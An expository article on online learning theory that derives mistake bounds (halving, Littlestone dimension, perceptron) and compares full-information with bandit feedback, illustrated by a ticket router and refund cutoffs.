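# Mistake bounds and bandit feedback: online learning in deployed systems that have no separate test phase

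## The prediction game and the two kinds of feedback

Online learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with systems that keep learning while they are in use. Such a system takes in one input at a time, makes a prediction, gets some feedback on it, and may change before the next input arrives. A familiar example is a spam filter that adjusts whenever its user moves a message out of the junk folder. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) gives the newer example of language models whose developers revise them after users flag responses. The theory concerns how many errors such a system can make over its whole life, and how much that number depends on what the feedback contains.

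### From a train-test split to rounds

The more common way to build a predictor is supervised learning with a train-test split. A developer collects examples, each consisting of an input and its correct label, such as an email labeled "spam" or "legitimate", and splits them into a training set and a holdout set. A learning algorithm fits a rule to the training set. The developer then freezes the rule, runs it on the holdout set, and counts the errors. If the holdout examples had no influence on the rule and come from the same source as the inputs the rule will receive later, the error rate on them is a fair estimate of the error rate in use.

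Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, describes this arrangement as a training phase, in which all the learning happens, followed by a working phase, in which mistakes start to count. In the online setting, by contrast, "there is no separate set of training examples". The learner has to predict from the first example, before it has learned anything, and that prediction counts like any other.

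Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) use papayas to explain the difference between supervised and online learning. The supervised learner buys a bunch, tastes them all, works out a rule for telling which are tasty, and only then uses the rule to choose papayas. The online learner has no practice bunch. It must guess whether each papaya is tasty before tasting it, and then it learns from the taste.

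Written out, with x_t for the input in round t and y_t for its correct label, one round of online learning has four steps:

1. An input x_t arrives.
2. The learner predicts a label, ŷ_t.
3. The learner receives feedback on the prediction.
4. The learner may update the rule that it will use in round t + 1.

The game runs for T rounds, where T may be very large. The learner gets no feedback on x_t until after step 2, so its prediction is a test on a fresh example, much like a prediction on a holdout example. At step 4 the same example becomes training data, so the game has no separate test phase.

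A holdout score measures the accuracy of one fixed rule. An online learner keeps changing its rule, and the one it uses in round 500 may have little in common with the one it used in round 1, so its running error count measures the whole procedure. A low total therefore does not guarantee that the final rule is accurate.

### Which sequences the learner may face

The problem needs some limit, because an unlimited opponent could wait for each prediction and then declare a different label correct. The usual limit is a hypothesis class, H, which is a set of functions, called hypotheses, that each assign one of the k possible labels to every possible input. The learner knows H from the start. Its performance is measured against H, but in most of the theory it need not predict with any single member of H and may, for instance, take a vote among them.

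A sequence of inputs and labels is realizable if some hypothesis in H, unknown to the learner, labels all of it correctly. In the agnostic setting, even the best hypothesis in H may make mistakes. Realizability is a strong assumption for a real product, where some labels are wrong and the candidate rules are all approximations, but the mathematics is simplest in the realizable setting, and the agnostic results build on it.

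Researchers call the source of the sequence an adversary when they analyse the worst case, but the term does not imply that anybody wishes the learner ill. An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance. *On-Line Learning with an Oblivious Environment and the Power of Randomization* (Maass, 1991) introduced this model, in which the examples may come in any order and need not be random, but do not depend on the learner's behaviour. Customers who write to a company without knowing or caring how its software sorts their messages are roughly oblivious. An adaptive adversary chooses each round after seeing the learner's past predictions. Spammers who reword a message after a filter blocks it are closer to an adaptive adversary.

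In the formal game of *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024), the adaptive adversary is stronger than the spammer. If the learner picks its label at random, this adversary sees the probabilities before deciding how to choose the correct label, though it does not see the outcome of the draw. It also doesn't have to commit to a perfect hypothesis at the start, as long as its feedback remains consistent with at least one member of H. Against a learner that uses no randomness, an adaptive adversary is no more powerful than one that fixes the sequence in advance, because anyone who knows the algorithm can work out all its predictions and write down the worst sequence before round 1.

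### Counting mistakes without a forecast of the data

A mistake is a round in which ŷ_t differs from y_t. A mistake bound for a learning algorithm on a class H is a number that its total mistakes never exceed, on any realizable sequence, however long. The optimal mistake bound of H is the smallest such number that any algorithm can achieve:

opt(H) = min over algorithms A of [ max over realizable sequences S of (mistakes of A on S) ].

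For a learner that randomizes, the count inside the brackets is the expected number of mistakes.

Because a mistake bound is a maximum over sequences, it requires no assumption that the future will resemble the past. A holdout estimate uses one sample to estimate performance on inputs outside it, so it needs some link between the two, and the standard assumption is that both come from the same probability distribution. A mistake bound covers every realizable sequence, including the one the system receives after deployment, whether or not June's inputs look like May's. Littlestone makes this explicit by allowing an adversary to select and order the examples.

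The bound still requires that one hypothesis in H be right throughout. The inputs may drift by any amount, but the correct way of labelling them can change only if H already contains a hypothesis that anticipates the change. If a company reorganizes its departments halfway through the year and no hypothesis in H allows for that, the sequence stops being realizable and the bound no longer applies.

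A second drawback, which Littlestone also states, is that the bound does not show when the mistakes will occur. An adversary could repeat one easy input indefinitely before moving on to inputs that the learner does not yet know how to label. A learner with a bound of 20 might make all 20 mistakes in its first hour, or run for a year without an error and make them all the following morning. A long record without mistakes is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because it may only show that the inputs have been repetitive.

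Outside the realizable case, a fixed ceiling on mistakes is too much to ask, since the best hypothesis in H may itself go on making errors for as long as the game lasts. One can let the ceiling grow with the number of errors that the best hypothesis makes, and Filmus and colleagues do this. The more common measure is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed hypothesis in hindsight. When the loss is simply one per mistake,

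regret = (learner's mistakes) − min over h in H of (mistakes of h on the same sequence).

If a learner gets 130 of 1,000 inputs wrong and the best hypothesis in H would have got 100 wrong, the learner's regret is 30. On a realizable sequence, the best hypothesis makes no mistakes, so the regret equals the number of mistakes. Filmus and colleagues note that, in general, the number of mistakes is at least as large as the regret. It can be much larger, because a learner that is wrong half the time can have zero regret if no hypothesis in H does better.

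### What comes back at step 3

Everything so far leaves the content of the feedback open. There are two standard versions, which Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, set side by side:

- Under full-information feedback, the learner receives y_t, the correct label, whatever it predicted.
- Under bandit feedback, the learner receives only one bit, which is 1 if ŷ_t = y_t and 0 otherwise.

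Bandit feedback is named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler who pulls one lever learns what that lever paid but not what the others would have paid.

When the prediction is right, both versions give the learner the same information, because "correct" identifies the label. They can differ only after a mistake, when full information reveals the right label but bandit feedback rules out only the predicted one, leaving k − 1 possible.

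With two labels, a wrong prediction leaves only k − 1 = 1 possible label. A learner that predicted "spam" and is told "wrong" can conclude that the message was legitimate, so the two kinds of feedback are equivalent. Littlestone worked with two labels throughout, so the learner he describes, which finds out only whether its response was correct, has what is now called full information.

With three labels, the two kinds of feedback are no longer equivalent. In the smallest case, a single input arrives repeatedly, and three hypotheses label it A, B and C respectively. Under full information, a learner makes at most one mistake, since the first round reveals the correct label. Under bandit feedback, a learner that does not randomize may make two mistakes, guessing A and then B, before it knows that the answer is C. With k labels and k such hypotheses, the same argument gives a worst case of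 k − 1 mistakes under bandit feedback and one under full information.

On a realizable sequence, a learner can also discard hypotheses faster under full information than under bandit feedback. After a mistake under full information, it can discard every hypothesis that did not assign y_t to x_t. Bandit feedback lets it discard only the hypotheses that made the same wrong prediction, so those that predicted a different wrong label remain.

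### A ticket router with 10 departments

Suppose a company sorts incoming customer-support tickets into 10 departments, so k = 10. Its engineers have written a set H of 1,024 candidate rules, each of which assigns every possible ticket to one department. Exactly one rule in H is right about every ticket, so the sequence of tickets is realizable, but nobody knows which rule it is.

The company could collect feedback in two ways. Staff could record the right department for each ticket, which is full information. Or they could only click a button marked "wrong department" when a ticket reaches them by mistake, without recording the right one. This is bandit feedback, assuming staff click the button for every misrouted ticket, so that no click means the ticket went to the right department.

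The router uses the same simple method in both versions. It keeps a list of the rules that the feedback has not yet contradicted and sends each ticket to the department with the most votes from those rules. The three rounds below use illustrative vote counts.

| Round | Ticket | Right department | Staff record the right department | Staff only click "wrong department" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "You charged me twice and the parcel never came" | Shipping | Sent to Billing, wrong; 240 rules left | Sent to Billing, wrong; 720 rules left |
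| 2 | "I can't reset my password" | Accounts | Sent to Accounts, right; 96 rules left | Sent to Accounts, right; 270 rules left |
| 3 | The round 1 ticket again, from another customer | Shipping | Sent to Shipping, right; 96 rules left | Sent to Returns, wrong; 166 rules left |

In round 1, 304 of the 1,024 rules name Billing, 240 name Shipping, 160 name Returns, and the other 320 are spread across the remaining seven departments. The router picks Billing in both versions, but the correct department is Shipping. If staff record the correct department, only the 240 rules that named Shipping stay on the list. If they only click the button, the router can drop the 304 rules that named Billing but has to keep the other 720, including 480 that were also wrong.

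In round 2, the router correctly chooses Accounts in both versions. The record confirms this in one version and the absence of a click confirms it in the other, so the router drops every rule that named anything else. The lists still differ in length, but only because they differed at the start of the round.

In round 3 with full information, every remaining rule assigns this ticket to Shipping, so the router cannot get it wrong again. With bandit feedback, the router has learned only that Billing is wrong. Of its 270 remaining rules, 104 assign the ticket to Returns, 96 to Shipping and 70 elsewhere, so the router sends it to Returns and misdirects the same complaint a second time. With unlucky votes, it could try all nine wrong departments before reaching Shipping.

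### Origins

Much of this framework dates from 1988. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied a learner that submits a complete hypothesis and asks whether it matches the target. The reply is either "yes" or a counterexample, an input on which the hypothesis and the target disagree. Littlestone instead counted mistakes on single predictions, a measure he traced to work by Barzdin and Freivald in 1972, and showed that the two models are nearly interchangeable. An algorithm that makes at most M mistakes can be turned into one that needs at most M + 1 of Angluin's queries, and one that needs at most Q queries can be turned into one that makes at most Q mistakes.

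A few years later, Auer, Long and colleagues introduced the weaker feedback in *On the Complexity of Function Learning*. In their variant, the learner finds out that its answer was wrong but not what the right answer was, as happens in some control problems. The usual reference for the first general bound on how much this can increase the number of mistakes is Auer and Long (1999), *Structural Results About On-Line Learning Models with and without Queries*, the journal version of work they presented in 1994. Braverman and colleagues have since applied the weaker feedback to Angluin's model, where a user supplies an input that the deployed model gets wrong but doesn't supply the correct answer.

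## Deriving a mistake bound when the correct answer is revealed

With full-information feedback and a realizable sequence, we can prove a mistake bound that does not grow with T. The simplest proof is for the voting method that the ticket router uses.

### Halving the list of rules

Let V_t be the set of rules in H that agree with every correct label revealed before round t, so that V_1 = H. For any label y, let V_t(y) be the rules in V_t that assign y to the current input x_t. The router's method is the halving algorithm, which Littlestone describes for two labels: it predicts the y for which V_t(y) is largest. The same argument works for any number of labels:

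1. Suppose the prediction ŷ_t is wrong. The feedback reveals y_t, and the learner keeps only the rules that named it, so V_{t+1} = V_t(y_t).
2. Since ŷ_t won the vote, |V_t(y_t)| ≤ |V_t(ŷ_t)|.
3. No rule assigns two labels to one input, so these two groups do not overlap, and together they contain at most |V_t| rules. The smaller group has at most half of them: |V_{t+1}| ≤ |V_t| / 2.
4. Correct predictions never lengthen the list, so after M mistakes at most |H| / 2^M rules remain.
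5. Because the sequence is realizable, at least one rule always survives. Hence 1 ≤ |H| / 2^M, which rearranges to M ≤ log2 |H|.

The ticket router starts with 1,024 rules, and log2 1,024 = 10. If staff record the right department each time, the router misdirects at most 10 tickets, however many it handles. The bound does not depend on the number of departments. The argument also applies from any later round onward. In the earlier example, 96 rules remained after round 2, and log2 96 is about 6.6, so the router could make at most six more mistakes.

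Sutherland and Hu (2025), in *Online Learning*, compare halving with a learner that follows any one surviving rule. Each mistake by that learner may eliminate only the rule it followed, so its mistake bound is |H| − 1, or 1,023 for the router. Halving's majority vote is wrong only when at least half of the surviving rules are wrong, so each mistake eliminates at least half of them.

For some classes, the bound log2 |H| is much higher than the number of mistakes the learner can make. Suppose there are 1,024 types of ticket, and each of 1,024 rules flags exactly one type as fraud. On any ticket, all the surviving rules but one vote "not fraud", so the learner predicts "not fraud". If that prediction is wrong, only the rule that flags this type survives, and the learner has found the correct rule. It therefore makes at most one mistake, although log2 |H| is 10.

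The formula fails when H is infinite, since log2 |H| is then infinite too and "half of the rules" may have no clear meaning. An infinite class can still be easy to learn. If there are infinitely many ticket types and each rule again flags one of them, a learner that predicts "not fraud" until it is wrong still makes at most one mistake. Difficulty therefore depends on how long an adversary can keep contradicting the learner while some rule in H remains consistent with all the adversary's answers, rather than on the number of rules.

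### Mistake trees

A mistake tree is a plan for such an adversary. Each branching point has an input, and the two edges leading down from it have different labels for that input. A path from the top of the tree to the bottom is a sequence of labelled inputs. H shatters the tree if, for every such path, some rule in H gives all the labels along it. In a complete tree, all these paths have the same length, which is the tree's depth. The Littlestone dimension of H, written L(H) or just L, is the depth of the deepest complete tree that H shatters. If H shatters complete trees of every depth, L is infinite.

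If H shatters a tree of depth L, no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than L mistakes. The adversary starts at the top of the tree and presents the input there. The learner's prediction can match the label on at most one of the two edges, so the adversary declares the label on the other edge correct, moves down that edge, and presents the next input. After L rounds the learner has made L mistakes, and because H shatters the tree, some rule in H agrees with every label the adversary announced. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), which applies the theory to checking the reasoning of language models, likewise interprets the two edges as the adversary's ability to cause a mistake whatever the learner predicts. It credits Daniely and colleagues with extending the theory from two labels to many in 2011.

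A learner can always make at most L mistakes, though this is less obvious. Littlestone proved it with the Standard Optimal Algorithm, which keeps the same list V_t as halving but predicts the label y with the largest dimension L(V_t(y)) rather than the label with the most votes.

Each mistake lowers the dimension of the surviving list by at least one. Let d = L(V_t), and suppose the algorithm predicts ŷ_t, the correct label is y_t ≠ ŷ_t, and the dimension does not fall. Then V_t(y_t) still has dimension d. The algorithm predicts the label whose group has the largest dimension, so V_t(ŷ_t) also has dimension at least d. Each group therefore shatters a complete tree of depth d. A new tree with x_t at the top, one of these trees under the edge marked ŷ_t and the other under the edge marked y_t, has depth d + 1. V_t shatters this tree, which contradicts the definition of d. Since the dimension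 starts at L(H), falls with every mistake and cannot go below zero while a rule survives, the algorithm makes at most L(H) mistakes.

The two arguments meet exactly. For deterministic learners under full information,

opt(H) = L(H).

Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, point out that this exactness is unusual, since most such dimensions in learning theory give a problem's difficulty only up to constant factors. Other researchers have defined a version of the dimension for the weaker bandit feedback.

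Littlestone gives a small example in which Halving can make one more mistake than the Standard Optimal Algorithm. There are nine rules and two labels, 0 and 1. Five rules label the first input 0 and four label it 1. Each of the five labels exactly one other input 1, and that input is different for each rule, so their dimension is 1. The four give every possible combination of labels to two further inputs, so their dimension is 2. Halving predicts 0 because more rules do. If it is wrong, the four remain, and the adversary can force two more mistakes, making three. The Standard Optimal Algorithm predicts 1 because the four have the higher dimension. If it is wrong, the five remain, and it can make only one more mistake. It never makes more than two mistakes in total.

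The algorithm has two practical drawbacks. To choose each prediction, it must compute the dimension of several sets of rules, which may be very hard. Its predictions, taken over all inputs, also may not match any single rule in H, which is a problem for a company that may only deploy rules from an approved list. A proper learner always predicts with a member of H. *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* (2026) shows that a randomized proper learner can keep its expected mistakes to the order of L log T, which grows slowly with the number of rounds T.

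### Eight cutoffs for a late parcel

Suppose the company's software also has to predict whether a supervisor will grant a refund for a parcel that is between one and seven days late. The supervisor grants it if the number of days late is at least some cutoff a, which the software does not know. The cutoff can be any whole number from 1 to 8, and a cutoff of 8 means none of these parcels earns a refund. H therefore contains eight rules, defined on seven ordered points. Computer scientists call these rules thresholds, and Littlestone used this kind of class as an example.

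A complete mistake tree of depth 3 has a parcel four days late at the top. The "refund" edge leads to a parcel two days late, and the "no refund" edge leads to one six days late. The two-day parcel's edges lead to parcels one and three days late, and the six-day parcel's edges lead to parcels five and seven days late. The tree has eight paths, and each is consistent with exactly one cutoff. For instance, "no refund" at four days, "refund" at six and "no refund" at five leave only a = 6.

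No deeper complete tree exists, because a tree of depth 4 would require 16 different rules. It has 16 paths, and any two of them disagree about the label of some input. The dimension is therefore exactly 3. In the following example game, the Standard Optimal Algorithm faces a tie in every round and may choose either label.

| Round | Parcel | Cutoffs still possible | Prediction | Announced answer | Cutoffs left |
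|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 days late | 1 to 8 | Refund | No refund | 5 to 8 |
| 2 | 6 days late | 5 to 8 | No refund | Refund | 5 and 6 |
| 3 | 5 days late | 5 and 6 | Refund | No refund | 6 |

After three mistakes in three rounds, only one cutoff remains, so the learner makes no more mistakes. The adversary forced as many mistakes as possible by splitting the remaining cutoffs evenly. If it had started with the seven-day parcel, the learner would have predicted "refund", and if that had been wrong, only a = 8 would have remained.

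Now suppose the same seven parcels arrive in order, from one day late to seven, under the same rules. The same learner predicts "no refund" until a parcel earns one, so it makes at most one mistake. The adversary's choice of order accounts for the other two mistakes.

### A continuous scale

If lateness can take any value, say from 0 to 1 week, there are infinitely many cutoffs, and an adversary can keep splitting them forever. In the strategy Sutherland and Hu give, the adversary presents the midpoint between the greatest lateness it has declared not refundable and the smallest it has declared refundable, then contradicts the learner's prediction. It might begin with 0.5 (no refund), then 0.75 (refund), then 0.625. After 20 rounds the possible cutoffs still fill an interval about a millionth of a week wide, so some rule in H fits all the answers and the game can continue. The learner is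 wrong in every round, so L is infinite.

Yet this class is about as easy to learn as any when the inputs are a random sample. The usual measure of difficulty in that setting is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that H can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds because no cutoff refunds the earlier of two parcels while refusing the later one. The VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension but can be far smaller, as it is here, where the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

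Suppose the learner has seen n parcels drawn independently from one distribution and now faces another from the same distribution. It can be wrong only if the new parcel falls between the latest refused parcel and the earliest refunded one. The new parcel is then the nearest to the cutoff on its side among all n + 1 parcels. At most two parcels can be nearest in this sense, and every parcel is equally likely to have come last, so the chance of a mistake is at most 2/(n + 1). After 999 parcels, that bound is 0.2%. Summing the bounds over the first 1,000 rounds gives fewer than 15 expected mistakes, compared with the 1,000 that the midpoint adversary would have forced.

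A holdout test on random parcels would correctly estimate this learner's error rate at about 0.2%. If an adversary then chose the parcels, it could start from the small remaining gap and make the learner wrong in every later round. The dimension accounts for inputs chosen this way, while the test measures performance only on typical inputs.

The infinite dimension also depends on unlimited precision. A refund rule based on a price between 1 and 1,000,000 cents has 1,000,001 possible cutoffs, counting "never", and its dimension is only 19. Real software always limits precision, so the adversary eventually runs out of midpoints. Knowing the inputs in advance would also limit the number of cutoffs that matter. A learner with a list of the 1,000 parcels to come, in any order, would have to tell apart only 1,001 cutoffs and could make at most nine mistakes.

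### The perceptron

Neither halving nor the Standard Optimal Algorithm is practical when H is very large. The perceptron, which Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, handles an infinite class with little computation. It predicts one of two labels, +1 or −1, from an input x, which is a list of numbers. It keeps a list w of weights, one for each number in x, all starting at zero. In each round it multiplies each number by its weight, adds the products to get w · x, and predicts the sign of the total. If the correct label y differs from the prediction, it replaces w with w + yx. Otherwise it leaves w unchanged.

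A bound requires two conditions. The first is that no input has length greater than R, where the length ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The second is that some list of weights v, of length 1, separates the two labels with room to spare: y(v · x) ≥ ρ for every input and its label. The number ρ is called the margin. The learner need not know v or ρ. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, give a short proof of the bound that Novikoff found in 1962, and it amounts to three steps:

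1. Each mistake adds yx to w, which raises v · w by y(v · x), and so by at least ρ. After M mistakes, v · w ≥ Mρ.
2. Each mistake changes ‖w‖² by 2y(w · x) + ‖x‖². The first term is not positive, because the prediction was wrong, and the second is at most R². After M mistakes, ‖w‖ ≤ R√M.
3. Since v has length 1, v · w cannot exceed ‖w‖. So Mρ ≤ R√M, which gives M ≤ (R/ρ)².

A spam filter can represent a message as a vector with a 1 for each vocabulary word that is present and a 0 for each that is absent. If no message has more than 100 different words, R = √100 = 10. Suppose that eight words are typical of spam and eight of legitimate mail, and that every message contains at least two more of the eight words typical of its own class than of the eight typical of the other. The vector v that gives the spam words a weight of 1/4, the legitimate words −1/4, and all other words 0 has length √(16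 × 1/16) = 1, and its margin is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. The perceptron therefore makes at most (10/0.5)² = 400 mistakes, even though nobody specifies which 16 words matter.

The bound does not depend on vocabulary size, so it is 400 for ten thousand words and for ten million. *Learning Depth-3 Circuits with Polynomial Savings* (2026) depends on this property in a new method for learning a class of logical circuits. The bound is sensitive to the margin, however. If messages contain only one more word from their own side than from the other, ρ falls to 0.25 and the bound rises to 1,600.

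The margin also makes a finite bound possible. Perceptron rules divide the inputs by a flat boundary, as a cutoff divides a line. Blondal, Hatami and colleagues (2025) note in *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces* that the Littlestone dimension of these rules is infinite even with only two numbers per input. If all inputs have length 1 and lie at least ρ from the boundary, the dimension is at most 1/ρ², however many numbers describe each input. The midpoint adversary needs inputs ever closer to the boundary, which the margin rules out.

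Other algorithms have better mistake bounds under other conditions. Littlestone's Winnow multiplies its weights instead of adding to them as the perceptron does. If a message is spam exactly when it contains at least one of r particular words, out of a vocabulary of n, Winnow makes at most 2r log2 n + 2 mistakes, which is 134 for five words out of 10,000. For inputs with few entries and a small margin, *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) cites an algorithm whose bound grows as d log(R/ρ), where d is the number of entries in each input. With d = 2 and R/ρ = 1,000, the perceptron's bound is a million, while d log2(R/ρ) is about 20, which must still be multiplied by some constant.

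Real mail would eventually violate the separation condition. Mohri and Rostamizadeh show that the perceptron's bound then grows with the amount by which messages miss the margin. In the spam example, suppose that 50 messages are mislabeled and would have met the margin exactly with the correct label. Each misses the margin by 2ρ, which counts as a loss of 2, so the total loss is at most 100. The bound becomes (R/ρ + √100)² = (20 + 10)² = 900. Learners that vote can also handle the lack of a perfect rule by reducing the weight of a rule that errs instead of discarding it.

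### What randomness buys

A learner that chooses partly at random keeps the adversary from knowing its next prediction, but under full information this can reduce the optimal mistake bound by at most a factor of 2.

The proof, from Filmus and colleagues' 2024 paper on bandit feedback, turns any randomized learner A into a deterministic learner A′ that always predicts the label A is most likely to choose. When A′ is wrong, the correct label was not A's most likely choice, so A was wrong with probability at least 1/2. Over a whole sequence, A′ therefore makes at most twice as many mistakes as A makes in expectation. But the adversary can force L mistakes on any deterministic learner, so the best expected number of mistakes for a randomized learner lies between L/2 and L, whatever the number of labels.

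The mistake tree gives the same lower bound. An adversary can walk down a shattered tree of depth L and toss a fair coin at each node to decide which of the two labels is correct. The learner cannot predict the coin, so it errs with probability at least 1/2 in each of the L rounds. The adversary can toss all the coins before the game starts, so it does not need to see the learner's predictions.

How much randomness helps depends on the class. With the eight refund cutoffs, it reduces mistakes by the full factor of 2, from three to an expected 1.5. With the 1,024 fraud rules, it barely helps. An adversary can present one ticket type after another, toss a coin each time to decide whether it is the fraudulent one, and stop when the answer is yes. The expected number of rounds is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or just under 2, and the learner is wrong with probability 1/2 in each round, so it expects just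 under one mistake, compared with at most one for a deterministic learner.

This second tree is lopsided, since each "yes" ends the game. The 2023 paper by Filmus and colleagues shows that such trees matter. With two labels, the optimal expected number of mistakes is exactly half the greatest average length of a coin-toss walk, taken over all the trees that H shatters, balanced or not. The same paper notes that a factor of 2 can separate an error rate of 25% from one of 50%, which is no better than blind guessing with two labels.

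### Exact values for bands

Researchers know the exact Littlestone dimension of only a few natural classes. The general method of computing it slows down very quickly as the class grows, and there is strong evidence that no method is much faster for arbitrary classes, even for an approximate value. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, found the exact dimension for one of the simplest classes beyond thresholds, in which each rule outputs "yes" when a reading falls inside a band and "no" otherwise. Many alarms use such rules. Earlier work had established only that the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the logarithm of m, the number of possible readings.

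Daga and Ramu's answer uses the sequence 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 14, 20, 28, 40, ..., in which every term from 10 onward is twice the term two places before it. The dimension is the position of the last term that does not exceed m + 1, counting the first term as position 0. For m = 7 possible readings, m + 1 is 8 and the last such term is 7, in position 4, so the dimension is 4. For 4,095 readings it is 22. The proof assistant Lean has checked the formula for every m.

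The obvious way to learn a band is to answer "no" until the first "yes" is revealed, then run a binary search for each end. With 4,095 readings, an adversary can force this learner to make 23 mistakes. The adversary first presents the middle reading, 2,048, and declares it inside the band, which causes one mistake. The lower end may then be any of 2,048 readings, and so may the upper end. Each end is a threshold problem of dimension 11, so the adversary can force 22 more mistakes. An optimal learner avoids one of these 23 mistakes by answering "yes" to the middle reading even before it has seen a positive example. If that answer is wrong, every band containing the middle is ruled out, and the learner can make at most 21 more mistakes. For 50,847 of the 99,999 values of m below 100,000, an adversary can force the obvious learner to make one more mistake than the optimal learner.

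In the same example, with 4,095 readings, the best randomized learner's expected number of mistakes in the worst case is between 11.37 and 12, close to half of 22. A learner that could choose the order of the readings would make at most two mistakes, according to earlier work that Daga and Ramu cite. They also simulated 300 streams with a random band and the readings in random order. The obvious learner averaged 8.04 mistakes and their optimal learner 10.96. Their learner has the better guarantee, but it did worse on this data because it makes extra mistakes to guard against sequences that rarely occur by chance. A company with good reason to expect readings in random order would be better off with the obvious learner.

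Nobody has an exact formula for rules that depend on two or more readings at once, each with its own band. For randomized learners, Daga and Ramu give upper and lower bounds that differ by less than 0.64 of a mistake, and they conjecture that the lower bound is exact.

### The timing and the cost of mistakes

A mistake bound does not fix when the mistakes occur, and Filmus and colleagues show in their 2023 paper that an adversary can concentrate them in a fairly short game. Suppose there are two labels, and let M be the optimal expected number of mistakes for a randomized learner. In a game of no more than M rounds, the adversary can make the learner wrong half the time on average, which is no better than guessing. When M is large, it can force nearly M expected mistakes in little more than 2M rounds. If M = 1,000, just over 2,000 rounds are enough to force more than 760 expected mistakes.

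The total number of mistakes is a better guide to future performance if the inputs are drawn independently from one distribution. Mohri and Rostamizadeh describe a way to pick one of the rules the learner used along the way and bound its error rate on new inputs. In the spam example, with 400 mistakes in a million messages, the bound is about 2.6%, with 95% confidence. The observed rate was 0.04%, so almost all of the bound is an allowance for chance.

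The bound also counts every mistake equally. Most of the router's 10 errors might waste a few minutes of staff time each, but one could leave a report of a stolen card in the wrong queue over a weekend. Halving uses only votes and the Standard Optimal Algorithm uses only dimensions, so neither is designed to limit its mistakes to tickets where they do little harm. If the worst single mistake does C units of harm, a bound of 10 guarantees only that the total harm is at most 10C.

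## What the learner loses when it hears only right or wrong

The router's bound of 10 mistakes depends on staff recording the right department after every misdirected ticket. If they only click "wrong department", the same voting method still has a mistake bound that holds for any number of tickets, but the bound is higher and now depends on the number of departments.

### Eliminating rules without the answer

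Suppose n rules remain and the learner predicts the label with the most votes. The n votes go to at most k labels, so the winning label has at least n/k of them. If the prediction is wrong, the feedback contradicts exactly the rules that voted for it, and at most n(1 − 1/k) remain. After M mistakes, the list therefore has at most |H|(1 − 1/k)^M rules. As in the halving argument, at least one rule always survives, so

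1 ≤ |H|(1 − 1/k)^M, which rearranges to M ≤ ln |H| / (−ln(1 − 1/k)) < k ln |H|.

The last step holds because −ln(1 − 1/k) is greater than 1/k. For k = 2, the middle expression equals log2 |H|, the halving bound. With 10 departments, each mistake removes at least a tenth of the list, instead of at least half. The bound becomes ln 1,024 / (−ln 0.9), or about 65.8, so the router misdirects at most 65 tickets.

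That figure is a little high, because a mistake always removes a whole number of rules. When five rules remain, for example, a mistake removes at least one, which is a fifth of the list rather than a tenth. Filmus and colleagues allow for this in the last stage of the game and get a bound of k ln(|H|/k) + k − 1, which is 55 for the router. Counting whole rules from the start lowers the bound to 49. The first mistake removes at least 103 of the 1,024 rules and leaves at most 921, the next removes at least 93 of those, and so on until one rule is left.

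The bound of 49 mistakes is exact for the least favourable set of 1,024 rules. With such a set, the adversary can always find a ticket on which the surviving rules split as evenly as possible among the 10 departments, then reject whatever the router predicts. Under full information, it could force 10 mistakes with the same set, so telling the router only whether it was right or wrong multiplies the worst case by 4.9.

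### Why one mistake can become k − 1

The price of bandit feedback is the factor by which the best mistake bound grows when bandit feedback replaces full information, and it varies from class to class. The simplest class for which this factor is large generalizes the earlier example with labels A, B and C. It has k constant rules, each of which sends every ticket to one department. Under full information, a learner makes at most one mistake on this class.

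Under bandit feedback, a learner that tries each label once makes at most k − 1 mistakes on this class, and no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer. The first k − 1 predictions leave at least one label untried, so the adversary can answer "wrong" to all of them and still be consistent with the rule that always gives that label. With 10 departments, the bound is nine mistakes.

The bounds also differ by a factor of k − 1 in classes where the learner can make many more mistakes. Suppose there are d types of ticket and H contains every possible assignment of departments to types. Feedback on one type doesn't help with any other, so the mistakes add up to d under full information and (k − 1)d under bandit feedback. With three types and 10 departments, H has 1,000 rules and the bounds are 3 and 27. Daniely and Halbertal used this class to show that bandit feedback can multiply the mistake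 bound by k − 1.

### Splitting a learner into copies

The elimination bound is no help when H is infinite. Auer and Long found a bound that uses the Littlestone dimension L instead of the number of rules. They started from a learner that makes at most L mistakes when someone reveals the answers, such as the Standard Optimal Algorithm. Under bandit feedback nobody reveals them, so after an unexplained mistake the method makes a copy of this learner for each answer that could have been correct. Geneson and Tang (2024), in *Bounds on the price of feedback for mistake-bounded online learning*, describe a version in which the copies have weights:

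1. Start with one copy of weight 1. In each round, every copy votes for a label, and the system predicts the label with the greatest total weight.
2. If the prediction is right, change nothing. All the copies forget the round.
3. If it is wrong, replace each copy that voted for it with up to k − 1 new ones. Tell each new copy that a different one of the remaining labels was correct, and give it 1/k² of the old copy's weight. Copies that voted for another label keep their weight and forget the round.
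4. Let W be the total weight before a mistake. The copies that voted for the wrong label had at least W/k, since they won the vote. Their replacements have at most (k − 1)/k² of that weight, which is never more than a quarter. Each mistake therefore removes at least 3W/(4k).
5. After M mistakes, the total weight is at most (1 − 3/(4k))^M, which is at most e^(−3M/(4k)).
6. One copy has always received the correct label. The inputs it remembers, with those labels, form a realizable sequence, and it was wrong on every one of them, so there are at most L. Its weight is therefore at least 1/k^(2L).
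7. The total cannot be less than the weight of one copy. So 1/k^(2L) ≤ e^(−3M/(4k)), which gives M ≤ (8/3) L k ln k.

In the router, suppose the first copy sends a ticket to Billing and the feedback is only that this is wrong. Nine copies of weight 1/100 replace it, one of them updated with the true answer, Shipping. If four of the nine send the next ticket to Accounts and this is also wrong, each of the four splits into nine copies of weight 1/10,000. The system now has 41 copies instead of nine, but their total weight has fallen from 0.09 to 0.0536.

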